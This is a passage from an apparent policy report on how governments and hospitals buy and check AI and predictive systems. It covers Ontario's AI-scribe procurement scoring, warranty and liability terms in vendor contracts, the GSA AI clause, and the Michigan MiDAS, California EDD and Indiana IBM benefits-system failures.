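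Testing seems to have become more common since. Healthcare Dive reports that 82 percent of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated it for accuracy and 74 percent for bias. These figures come from a brief by the federal government's health technology office, ASTP (2025), which adds that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning, the share that checked the accuracy of all or most models rose from 62.6 percent in 2023 to 70.7 percent in 2024.

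Hospitals reported this themselves, and a hospital that answered "yes" may have run a careful trial or looked briefly at a few cases. So the percentages are probably an upper limit on the share of hospitals that tested their models well.

Hospitals that buy their models seem to test less than those that build them. eMarketer's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias* links the lack of testing to hospitals that cannot afford to develop AI in-house. These hospitals may test less because they trust the vendor's figures, but hospitals that build models also differ in other ways. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that large hospitals and those with high operating margins were more likely to develop their own tools. Hospitals in a larger system were 43 percentage points more likely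 than independent ones to develop their own predictive models. Hospitals that build models probably also have more data scientists, and they have to test a model as they build it.

Comparing models within the same hospital would avoid much of this problem. According to Richwine and colleagues, 74 percent of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2025 had models from the company that supplied their patient-records software, and 55 percent had models they had developed themselves. At least 29 percent therefore had both. If such a hospital tests its purchased models less than its own, a general shortage of money or staff cannot be the whole reason. Comparing two purchased models, one sold with an accuracy figure and one without, would be even better.

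### Four percent for accuracy

Ontario tested the accuracy of the AI scribes it was buying and then gave the results very little weight. AI scribes record a conversation between a doctor and a patient and draft the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors. Its *Tender-20123* describes the list, from which health-care providers have been able to buy since April 2025.

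The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province chose AI vendors. Bidders first had to attest that their systems met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored each bid out of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved vendors |
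|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Pricing, training and other business matters | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Independent security audit report | 20 | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
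| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy made up 4 percent of the score, and presence in Ontario made up 30 percent. A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum on any single criterion. A vendor that got zero for accuracy would still have passed, with 393 points, if its other scores were average. A vendor that got zero for its presence in Ontario would have needed a perfect score on everything else to pass.

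To judge accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals assessed the notes each system produced. They found mistakes in the notes of all 20 vendors that the agency later approved. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, including that there were "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

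Two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate. Vendors also produced the notes without the evaluators watching, and only signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, so the systems may have been worse than the test suggested. The test still revealed serious errors before the agency approved any vendor.

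In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026), doctors who use AI scribes argue that the most important finding was the agency's overreliance on unverified information from vendors. That criticism is fair for the security checks, where 11 of the 20 approved vendors submitted no independent security report or certification and the agency accepted their declarations that they had the necessary documents. It fits the accuracy check poorly, since the agency had evidence of errors from its own test.

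So neither an inflated accuracy claim nor an inability to check explains why the agency approved these systems. It may have put a high value on local suppliers, or expected doctors to catch the mistakes. A provincial body advised doctors to review every note, but the systems were not required to make them confirm that they had. Doctors might even check less carefully if they assume the province found every system on the approved list accurate.

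Supply Ontario rejects the criticism of its scoring weights, saying that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave appropriate weight to accuracy, security and bias. But the mandatory stage relied on vendors' own statements, so it could not make up for the low weight given to the test. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future purchases and to consider live demonstrations.

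Participants in a discussion published by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, noted that the findings apply to scribes in use through summer 2025 and that the technology is changing quickly. Today's scribes may make fewer mistakes. The scoring problem would remain, though, because a buyer that gives accuracy 4 percent of the points is unlikely to favour the best of the new systems.

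### Persuaded or unable to check

There is little direct evidence that vendors' claims persuaded buyers. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives influenced how cities saw the benefits and risks of AI. In another Ontario case, a ministry did not address gaps in a vendor's test reports on an identity-checking system that uses facial recognition. The test sample was too small and did not represent the province's population. The auditors do not say whether the ministry believed the results or its staff missed the problem.

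Researchers have found much more evidence that buyers could not check systems than that buyers believed exaggerated claims about them. Buyers lacked experts, vendors refused to answer questions, or contracts left no room for testing. But interviews are more likely to reveal these obstacles than misplaced trust. An official can easily say that the office has no data scientist, whereas one who believed an exaggerated claim may still not know it was exaggerated, or may be embarrassed to admit it. None of these researchers compared buyers who had heard different claims about the same system, so they could have missed even a large effect of those claims.

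Buyers described as unable to check an AI system can sometimes measure how often it is wrong without seeing how it works, provided they can get a trial and know the right answers. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that colleges generally cannot inspect the models they buy to predict which students will drop out, because vendor contracts forbid it. But a college receives the predictions and later learns who dropped out, so it can count the errors, both overall and for each group of students.

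To learn whether buyers do little checking because the vendor's claim persuades them or because they can't easily check it, researchers would have to vary both the claim and the ease of checking. Suppose 300 agencies are about to buy similar fraud detectors. Lying to the agencies about accuracy would be unethical, but the researchers could vary when each agency sees the vendor's figure. Half would see it before they decided on testing and set their review budgets, and half only afterwards. The researchers would also offer half of each group a free team to test the system on 400 of the agency's own cases.

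The next table uses invented numbers to show what share of agencies would test the system under different explanations.

| Main obstacle to testing | Figure after budget, no team | Figure before budget, no team | Figure after budget, free team | Figure before budget, free team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim persuades them | 60 percent | 30 percent | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| They cannot check | 20 percent | 20 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |
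| They bear little of the harm | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |

If reliability claims persuade buyers, agencies that see the vendor's figure early will turn down even a free test more often than agencies that see it later. If buyers lack the means to check, most will accept the test no matter when they see the figure. Agencies that don't care about the errors will turn it down either way. Real agencies would probably show a mix of these patterns.

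With 300 agencies, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 16-point effect of seeing the figure early. It would need a larger sample to detect whether the free team changes that effect, unless the change was about 32 points or more. The GovAI Coalition, which has over 600 member organisations, would be a good place to recruit, though few members are likely to be buying the same kind of system at the same time. Vendors might also mention their accuracy in an early sales call, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

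The researchers should also record how many hours of review each agency budgets. Once the budgets are final, they should test every system themselves to see which agencies budgeted too few.

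## Writing reliability into the contract

Whether a vendor is liable for an inflated accuracy figure depends mostly on the contract. Suppose a salesperson tells the unemployment agency, "Our system is 98 percent accurate," and the agency chooses the vendor partly because of that figure. Depending on the contract's terms, the salesperson's statement may be an enforceable promise or have no legal force.

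### From sales pitch to signature

In the United States, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods, and every state except Louisiana has adopted it. A seller creates an express warranty by making a statement of fact about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain" (New York State Senate, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, 2014). Under the same rule, as published by the Hawaii State Legislature, the seller doesn't have to use the word "warrant" or intend to make a warranty, but opinion or praise alone does not create one.

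"Industry-leading accuracy" is sales talk, while "98 percent accurate" is probably a warranty because it states a fact that someone can test. OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample* lists a case in which a seller warranted a hay baler by saying it was only two years old and had been used for one year. Under another Oregon case, a seller can create a warranty by bringing someone else's statement into the negotiations. A vendor who gives a buyer a favorable report by outside auditors may therefore be responsible for its figures.

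Even an enforceable warranty may guarantee less than the buyer thinks. A system can meet a warranted accuracy of 98 percent when most of its flags are wrong.

Courts disagree about whether the buyer must have relied on the seller's statement, which matters to a buyer that runs its own tests. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis* (1990), a dispute over the sale of a magazine business, New York's highest court let a buyer enforce a warranty it had come to doubt before the sale closed, because the buyer had bargained for the promise itself. But in *Galli v. Metz* (1992), a federal court applying New York law held that a buyer may lose the claim if the seller disclosed the problem before closing and the buyer closed without reserving its rights. If a joint pilot shows 90 percent accuracy and the agency still signs a contract promising 98, the agency should add a term saying that its tests do not waive any of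 its rights. Otherwise, it could end up with weaker rights than a buyer that never tested the system.

Two implied warranties can arise even if the seller says nothing about accuracy. A merchant implicitly promises that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A seller who knows the buyer's particular purpose, and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose the goods, implicitly promises that they suit that purpose. Neither warranty sets a numerical standard, so the agency would have to persuade a court that a detector with 28 percent precision is unfit for finding fraud. The Code also gives buyers a reason to test, because a buyer who refuses the seller's request to examine the goods before the sale loses these warranties for any defect that an examination should have revealed.

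Vendors can remove most of this protection. The words "as is" usually eliminate the implied warranties. An express warranty is harder to disclaim, because courts disregard a disclaimer that they can't reasonably reconcile with it. A whole-agreement clause, which says that the written contract contains all of both sides' promises, is often more effective. Courts then generally refuse to consider earlier statements that would add to the contract or contradict it. If "98 percent" appears only in the sales slides, the agency can't enforce it as a warranty. It might still sue for fraud, but it would normally have to show that the vendor knew the figure was false or didn't care whether it was true. In some states, a term saying that the buyer didn't rely on statements outside the contract can block that claim.

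Suppose the contract does commit the vendor to an error rate of no more than 2 percent. In the earlier example, an agency that reviewed nothing lost an extra $4 million a year because the true rate was 10 percent. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $1 million, the agency can recover at most a quarter of its loss. It may recover less, since such contracts often exclude indirect losses and the vendor will argue that the cost of wrong decisions is indirect.

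Much AI software falls outside these sales rules. Article 2 applies to movable goods, and courts have often extended it to software that a buyer installs. When a deal mixes goods and services, courts usually ask which part predominates. An agency that pays a subscription to use a fraud detector on the vendor's servers receives nothing movable, so many courts would apply ordinary contract law instead. A written promise of accuracy is still binding under that law, but the agency can't count on the implied warranties. A vendor of services usually owes only reasonable care, so a buyer that wants a particular result has to write it into the contract.

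### What vendors' contracts contain

The best available figures on actual contract terms come from TermScout, a company that reviews and certifies technology contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts in TermScout's database with software subscription contracts in general.

| Term | AI vendors | Software subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
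| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17 percent | 42 percent |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17 percent | 36 percent |
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88 percent | 81 percent |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38 percent | 44 percent |

AI vendors cap their liability about as often as other software companies do, but they promise less. Even the 17 percent may overstate the protection, because a warranty that a product matches its documentation doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy if the documentation gives no error rate, and many vendors' AI FactSheets didn't include one.

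These figures need some caution. Mack does not give the number of AI contracts or explain how they entered the sample. TermScout also benefits commercially if buyers distrust contracts that lack its certificates. It sells vendors one for fair terms and, as its *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains, another for AI terms.

Reworked, an outlet that covers workplace technology, reports that the standard terms of every major provider of AI to businesses disclaim warranties on the accuracy of outputs, exclude liability for indirect losses and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. Specialist vendors have used similar terms. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for instance, bought facial recognition under a contract that disclaimed any warranty of its accuracy.

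Large buyers can negotiate. Business Law Today (2024) urges companies that spend heavily on AI to seek buyer-friendly terms, including warranties and vendor liability, as far as is commercially reasonable. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that customers can also choose more expensive plans with higher liability caps.

A buyer could become more careful after reading in a disclaimer that the vendor won't guarantee the figure. But the lawyer who reads the disclaimer often has no say over how many reviewers the agency hires, and the official who decides that may have seen only the sales slides.

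### When a warranty weakens the buyer's own checks

A warranty can reveal how reliable a vendor believes its system to be. *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (Spence, 1977) showed that a warranty can signal quality to buyers who misjudge how often products fail, because a reliable product costs less to guarantee.

In the running example, an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a year and each uncaught error costs $500. Suppose a vendor offers to reimburse every uncaught error, and the agency reviews nothing. A vendor with a 2 percent error rate expects to pay $1 million a year and can add that to its price. A vendor with a 10 percent error rate would expect to pay $5 million, which is $4 million more than the same price increase would cover. It won't match the warranty unless its profit on the sale would otherwise be more than $4 million.

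A liability cap can stop a warranty from signaling which vendor is more reliable. If the contract limits payments to $1 million a year, both vendors expect to pay $1 million. Under the same cap, a better warranty would cover only errors above the promised 2 percent. The good vendor would then expect to pay almost nothing, and the bad one $1 million.

The signal also depends on someone finding the errors. If the agency discovers only one error in ten, the uncapped warranty costs the bad vendor $500,000 instead of $5 million, and the good vendor $100,000. The bad vendor might well accept that extra cost to win the contract.

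*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why sellers might reveal the quality of their products even when no rule requires it. The best seller has a reason to offer proof or a full warranty, then the next best does, and so on, until buyers assume that any seller who offers neither has the worst product. This requires buyers who can verify claims cheaply and are suspicious of sellers who stay silent. Buyers of AI often meet neither condition, which may be why so many vendors can leave the performance question blank.

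A generous warranty also weakens the buyer's reason to be careful. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, modelled a product whose failure depends on both the seller's quality and the buyer's care, when neither side can observe the other's contribution. Full cover gives the seller a strong reason to improve the product but leaves the buyer with no reason to take care, so the best warranty in their model covers only part of the loss.

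The next table applies this to a system with a true error rate of 10 percent, which the agency knows. A review costs $20 and catches 80 percent of errors. The last column shows the total cost of reviews and uncaught errors, regardless of who pays it.

| Vendor pays per uncaught error | Agency loses per uncaught error | Agency reviews | Uncaught errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | yes | 2,000 | $3 million |
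| $200 | $300 | yes | 2,000 | $3 million |
| $300 | $200 | no | 10,000 | $5 million |
| $500 | $0 | no | 10,000 | $5 million |

Once the vendor pays more than $250 per uncaught error, the agency stops reviewing and the total cost rises by $2 million. The overstated claim in the earlier example added the same amount, but here the increase happens without any deception.

Partial cover can discourage the vendor from improving the system. Suppose the vendor pays $200 per uncaught error and could cut the error rate from 10 to 4 percent. At 10 percent, the agency's reviewers miss 2,000 errors and the vendor pays $400,000. At 4 percent, reviewing would cost the agency more than it saves, so all 4,000 errors get through and the vendor pays $800,000. The vendor's bill would double even though the improvement would reduce the total cost by $1 million.

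The contract can avoid both problems if someone audits the system's raw output. Suppose the vendor pays $100 for every error the system makes, whether or not a reviewer catches it, and the auditor estimates the total from a random sample. Cutting the error rate from 10 to 4 percent would then reduce the vendor's bill from $1 million to $400,000. The agency would still bear the full $500 for each error it fails to catch, so it would review exactly when reviewing is worth the cost. Cooper and Ross's trade-off arises because neither side can observe what the other does, and the audit removes half of that problem by measuring how many errors the vendor's system makes.

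### Terms that keep buyers checking

Contract terms differ in how much checking they induce, and some that protect the buyer's money do little to keep anyone looking for errors.

| Contract term | Effect on the buyer's checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defined metric with an acceptance test | The buyer tests before paying | It does not cover later changes |
| Payment tied to audited results | The buyer keeps measuring | Both sides have money at stake in how auditors count errors |
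| Audit and data rights | The buyer is able to test | The buyer may never use them |
| Notice of model changes | The buyer knows when to test again | The vendor may not notice or report a change |
| Cover conditional on monitoring | The buyer loses cover if it stops checking | The vendor may refuse claims over small lapses |
| Performance insurance | The insurer has a reason to test | The buyer may relax once it has cover |

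An acceptance test needs a promise that both sides would measure in the same way. A good negotiation might turn "our system is 98 percent accurate" into "In a random sample of claims flagged by version 4.2, at least 60 percent will be fraudulent, as judged by two investigators who have not seen the system's scores." The contract should also specify how undecided cases count, and let the agency withhold payment and end the contract if the system fails the test.

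Under Article 2, a buyer who has accepted goods loses every remedy for a breach unless it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the breach or should have discovered it. This default rule gives buyers a reason to monitor, but only if their purchase counts as goods.

Tying payment to audits requires larger samples than ordinary monitoring does. If the true error rate is 10 percent, an estimate from 400 cases could easily be three percentage points too high or low, and in the example above each point is worth $100,000 a year. A sample of 2,000 would narrow the margin to about 1.3 points, but if establishing the right answer costs $500 per case, the audit would cost as much as the vendor's entire payment. The arrangement therefore suits decisions whose right answers are cheap to establish or soon become obvious.

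The choice of metric matters even more once money depends on it, as New York showed by penalizing missed shootings but not false alarms. American courts enforce agreed damages only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss from the breach, which usually means the buyer's own loss. An agency that bears $100 of each $500 error may therefore be unable to collect the $400 that falls on claimants. It could instead agree on a price that falls as the audited error rate rises, which courts are less likely to treat as a penalty.

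Under conditional cover, a vendor might promise to pay for errors only while the agency checks 100 random cases a month and reports what it finds. This directly counters the loss of care in Cooper and Ross's model. But a vendor could also use such a condition to escape a valid claim. The IAPP describes AI vendors whose promises to cover customers' legal claims may similarly apply only if customers follow the product instructions exactly. Reducing the cover in proportion to the missed checks would be fairer than cancelling it.

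An insurer could supply the independent judgment that many buyers lack. Munich Re has offered cover for the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began selling a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. An insurer that accepts an inflated accuracy figure loses money on payouts, so it has reason to test the system before setting a price. Even a buyer who doesn't want the insurance could get a quote to learn something about how risky the insurer thinks the system is.

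However, the market may be moving the other way. Honigman, an American law firm, reports that insurers increasingly limited or excluded coverage for AI losses in 2025 and 2026, and asks what a vendor's promise to pay is worth without insurance. The promise may be worth very little if the vendor is small and one large claim could bankrupt it.

### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana's contract with IBM shows what detailed performance standards can and can't do for a buyer. The contract predates today's AI and covered call centers and paperwork as well as software, but it concerned decisions about who qualifies for benefits. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), the state signed the ten-year, $1.3 billion agreement in December 2006. Under it, people would apply online or by phone instead of meeting a caseworker, and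 staff would decide cases centrally.

Indiana's contract with IBM ran to more than 160 pages plus attachments. It listed eight standards for judging IBM's work, including the state's satisfaction, and required IBM to pay set amounts if it missed certain targets. But the targets for processing accuracy applied only once every county was using the new system. The rollout stopped at 59 of 92 counties, so the accuracy targets never took effect. IBM did pay for missing timeliness targets. Meanwhile, federal officials passed on complaints that the state was wrongly removing people from benefits and denying applications without proper notice of the right to appeal.

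Problems appeared as soon as the pilot began, but the state extended the system to more counties and expanded IBM's work eleven times. In March 2009 it sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and in October it ended the contract. According to JD Supra, a legal commentary site, the expected automation never happened and the work went back to caseworkers.

In The Indiana Lawyer's *State, IBM contest $62 million award for canceled welfare contract*, the state's lawyer argues that IBM promised more than it could deliver. Even if that is true, it can't fully explain why the state decided to keep expanding, because officials already knew about the problems in the pilot. In the court case, the Indiana Supreme Court looked mainly to the contract's performance standards, and IBM's sales promises did not decide the outcome. One of those standards was IBM's efforts to help achieve the contract's aims, such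 as "efficient, accurate and timely" decisions. The contract provided that these aims could not expand IBM's obligations, and the court agreed with IBM that the aims alone created no duties.

In 2012 the trial judge rejected the state's claim and awarded IBM $12 million on top of $40 million it was already due. Law360's *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract* (2012) quotes the judge as saying, "Neither party deserves to win this case." The judge had treated IBM's payments for missed targets as an acceptable substitute for meeting them. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court disagreed, because the contract expressly preserved the state's right to terminate. It ruled that IBM's failures together amounted to a material breach. It also did not accept the recession and floods as excuses, since IBM had not used the contract's procedures for either.

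The Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019) upheld damages of $128 million for the state, which left IBM owing about $78 million after the fees the state owed it were subtracted. The contract capped direct damages at $125 million, though the state had paid IBM $437 million in the first three years. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *COA upholds $78 million for state in IBM suit, awards IBM interest*, an appeals court also refused the state another $36.5 million for the salaries of 98 new employees. The Supreme Court corrected the date from which the state owed IBM interest in October 2019, ten years after the state ended the contract (Indiana Courts, 2019).

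The standards eventually helped the state recover some of its money. They would have been more useful if the accuracy targets had applied from the first county and the system could not expand until it met them. In a 2019 partial dissent, one judge warned that vendors might respond to the ruling by refusing to work with the state or charging more to cover the risk. A tougher contract will probably cost the buyer more.

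### Model clauses and mandatory terms

Governments have started writing standard terms so that each office doesn't have to negotiate its own. The most important new American clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA) and took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including click-through software agreements.

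*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause requires the vendor to make "reasonable efforts" to design its model to prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The clause does not set an accuracy level. The government may run automated tests for truthfulness, safety and bias, and may suspend use at any time. If it terminates the contract because of the vendor's failures, the vendor's liability for shutdown costs can't exceed 25 percent of the order.

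The testing right is probably worth more to a careful buyer than the promise about accuracy. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the government can test the system as its own staff use it, which a separate demonstration model might not resemble. FEMA's contract gave the agency no such right. But the new right became weaker during drafting. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required vendors to provide the tools for automated testing, while the final clause requires only their best efforts to do so.

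Vendors must also use reasonable efforts to let the government try a new model alongside the old one before replacing it, with at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. They must report a change that materially degrades performance or truthfulness within seven days of identifying it, so a vendor that doesn't monitor its product may have nothing to report. If another company controls the underlying model, the vendor only has to pass on news of the model's retirement within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor.

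The clause covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and products in which they are a material feature. It does not cover conventional fraud detectors or gunshot sensors, even if their mistakes are serious. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its normal rules, and formal rulemaking will follow.

The European Commission has supported voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. In the full version, the buyer and supplier write the required accuracy and its metrics into an annex, but the clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. A city could therefore specify the accuracy it needs, sign the vendor's usual cap on liability, and receive little compensation if the system fell short.

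The GovAI Coalition offers American public bodies a template vendor agreement alongside its AI FactSheet. An agency that makes the completed FactSheet part of the contract could turn the vendor's answers into enforceable promises. Vendors would then have reason to answer more carefully, though some might leave even more of the form blank. An agency could prevent that by refusing to sign until the performance section contains a result and a description of the test.

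### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives some people rights that a vendor's contract can't remove. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

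The directive protects individuals, who can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data unless it is used for professional purposes. A public agency can't use the directive to claim for a fraud detector that is less accurate than advertised. Someone who wrongly loses benefits generally can't claim under it either, because financial loss alone does not qualify. Both have to rely on other law, and the agency's main protection remains its contract.

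A patient harmed because a defective sepsis model raised no alarm could have a claim against the manufacturer. The hospital's failure to check the model would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the hospital. A court can consider how the manufacturer presented the model when deciding whether it was defective, so overstating its accuracy could count against the manufacturer. Medical vendors therefore have a new reason to be careful about what they promise and to insist that hospitals monitor the system.

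## Oversight in use: benefits and fraud-detection systems

Failures of oversight are easiest to study in public benefits, because auditors, courts and inquiries can obtain records that private buyers keep confidential. The cases below all concern systems that flagged people for possible fraud or debt. The important questions in each case are what the vendor claimed, what the buyer knew, how much human review the buyer kept, how the errors were discovered and what else could explain the errors.

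### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In 2011 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) with private contractors. According to Justia's summary of a later court case, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency wanted the software to decide as much of the claims process as possible by itself. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, and judged cases from as far back as 2007.

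MiDAS compared what workers had told the agency with what their employers reported. When the two differed, it could issue a fraud finding "without any human intervention", as Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, told Michigan Public (2015). Workers got a questionnaire, but MiDAS counted failing to return it, or giving certain multiple-choice answers, as fraud. Someone who had stopped claiming benefits years earlier had little reason to check for messages from the agency.

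Many of the differences came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers report wages by quarter, while workers claim benefits by the week. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no earnings while collecting $300 a week for the other eight weeks. If the agency spreads the wages over the whole quarter, they come to $500 a week, and the worker seems to have hidden earnings. If it then treats all $2,400 of benefits as an overpayment, the worker owes that amount plus a penalty of four times as much, for a total of $12,000 before interest.

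The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its fraud findings in two batches. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts for the automatic decisions, and the 93 percent figure for MiDAS comes from these counts. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the counts for decisions with some staff involvement. The agency published it after reviewing about half of those 28,000 cases.

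| | Computer alone | Computer and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93 percent | 47.5 percent |

Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those that did not. The agency did not assign cases at random, so differences between the cases may explain some of that gap. The staff group's reversal rate of 47.5 percent is still terrible. In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, so the employees involved had either used the faulty method or failed to question it. Adding reviewers would have helped little unless the agency also changed the method.

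The agency had warnings that its fraud findings might be wrong. It established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud affirmed in only 8 percent of appeals. That was a good reason to check a random sample of findings, although it does not mean that 92 percent of all findings were wrong, because people who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice. This kept many from appealing in time, so the agency missed errors that their appeals could have revealed.

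The errors came to light mainly because claimants challenged the findings. Their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence of fraud, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and its large review followed after federal officials raised concerns.

### Who made the decisions in MiDAS

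Four claimants sued agency employees and three contractors, including the data company SAS. By 2022 the only remaining claim was that the fraud process had denied people a fair procedure. The defendants still in the case were two agency supervisors and two companies: FAST Enterprises, which configured its commercial software for the agency, and CSG Government Solutions, which managed the project.

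The companies argued that they could not be sued for violating constitutional rights, since the US Constitution mostly restrains governments. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected that argument in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022). Both companies' employees had worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. The court let the claim proceed but did not find the companies liable.

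According to that ruling, an agency witness testified that the agency alone set the rules MiDAS applied, but witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the questionnaires and notices. The court accepted that the agency had adopted its policy of treating silence as fraud before the agency began working with FAST. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in favor of the supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

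In a separate class action over the failure, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan's highest court ruled in July 2022 that the claimants could seek damages for violations of the state constitution. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million. It had already agreed to extensive reforms in 2017. According to Bridge Michigan, the agency has awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

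In describing the companies' work, the court discusses contracts, rules and forms but mentions no promise about how often the fraud findings would be right. Even a very high accuracy figure would not have justified removing review if the agency had counted what a mistake cost the accused. Suppose a review takes $40 of a caseworker's time and catches half of the wrong findings, and a wrong finding costs the accused $12,000, as it does the worker in the example. An agency that believed 99 percent of its findings were correct would still expect each $40 review to prevent $60 in losses. The actual agency bore none of that loss and stood to collect the money.

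Money and workload are therefore plausible explanations. David Blanchard, a lawyer suing the state, accused it of "balancing the books" on the backs of the jobless, according to a Guardian article preserved by the AI Incident Database. CSG told the agency in September 2014 that old cases made up a third of its workload and that the backlog would continue. The state had also tightened eligibility two years before MiDAS began. Gray, who became the agency's director in 2019, told Bridge Michigan that the low share of jobless people receiving benefits was "baked into the system". None of this proves that officials wanted false accusations, but it could explain why they did without review even if no vendor exaggerated anything.

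### California stops 1.1 million claims

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) used software to screen nearly 10 million unemployment claims for signs of fraud. Pondera Solutions, which Thomson Reuters had bought that March, supplied the software, and later versions are called Fraud Detect. It flagged 1.1 million claims, and EDD stopped payments on all of them without warning. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), 600,000 of those claims were legitimate, and the workers went several weeks without benefits while they proved their identity.

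The precision of the flags was therefore at most 45 percent, and probably lower, because EDD did not show that the other 500,000 claims were fraudulent. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers, points out that some workers with valid claims may not have answered requests for proof because their benefits had already run out or they had given up in frustration.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy organisation, put the system's "accuracy rate" at 46 percent when it asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Thomson Reuters. That figure is an estimate of precision, the share of flagged claims that were actually fraudulent. If the screen had missed no fraud, it would have sorted about 94 percent of all claims correctly and still stopped payments to 600,000 people with valid claims. A vendor could then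 have truthfully advertised 94 percent accuracy, though there is no sign that Thomson Reuters did.

The number of flags is somewhat uncertain. TPG Online Daily reports that the screen identified 3.5 million suspicious claims, about 1.9 million of which EDD had already disqualified. An earlier disqualification is weak evidence of fraud, so counting those claims as correct flags could make the software look much more accurate than it was. EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims during the pandemic because it had not received or processed documents in time, while unopened mail piled up in its offices. When workers appealed these decisions, the appeals board overturned 78 percent of them.

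### What EDD knew about the software

EDD had used Pondera's software before. In late 2014, EDD's investigators began reading up to 300 alerts a day, according to CalMatters (2023). Steve Sheehan, who managed them, wanted to hire more investigators and sign a longer contract, because "you need people to pull it out". EDD dropped the software in 2016. It now says the software cost more than it was worth and the existing system was catching the same cases.

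EDD had already learned that a flag was the start of an investigation. But in 2020 it had far more flags and much less time. At 300 flags a day, reading 1.1 million would have taken ten years. EDD used the flags to stop payments and left claimants to show that the flags were wrong.

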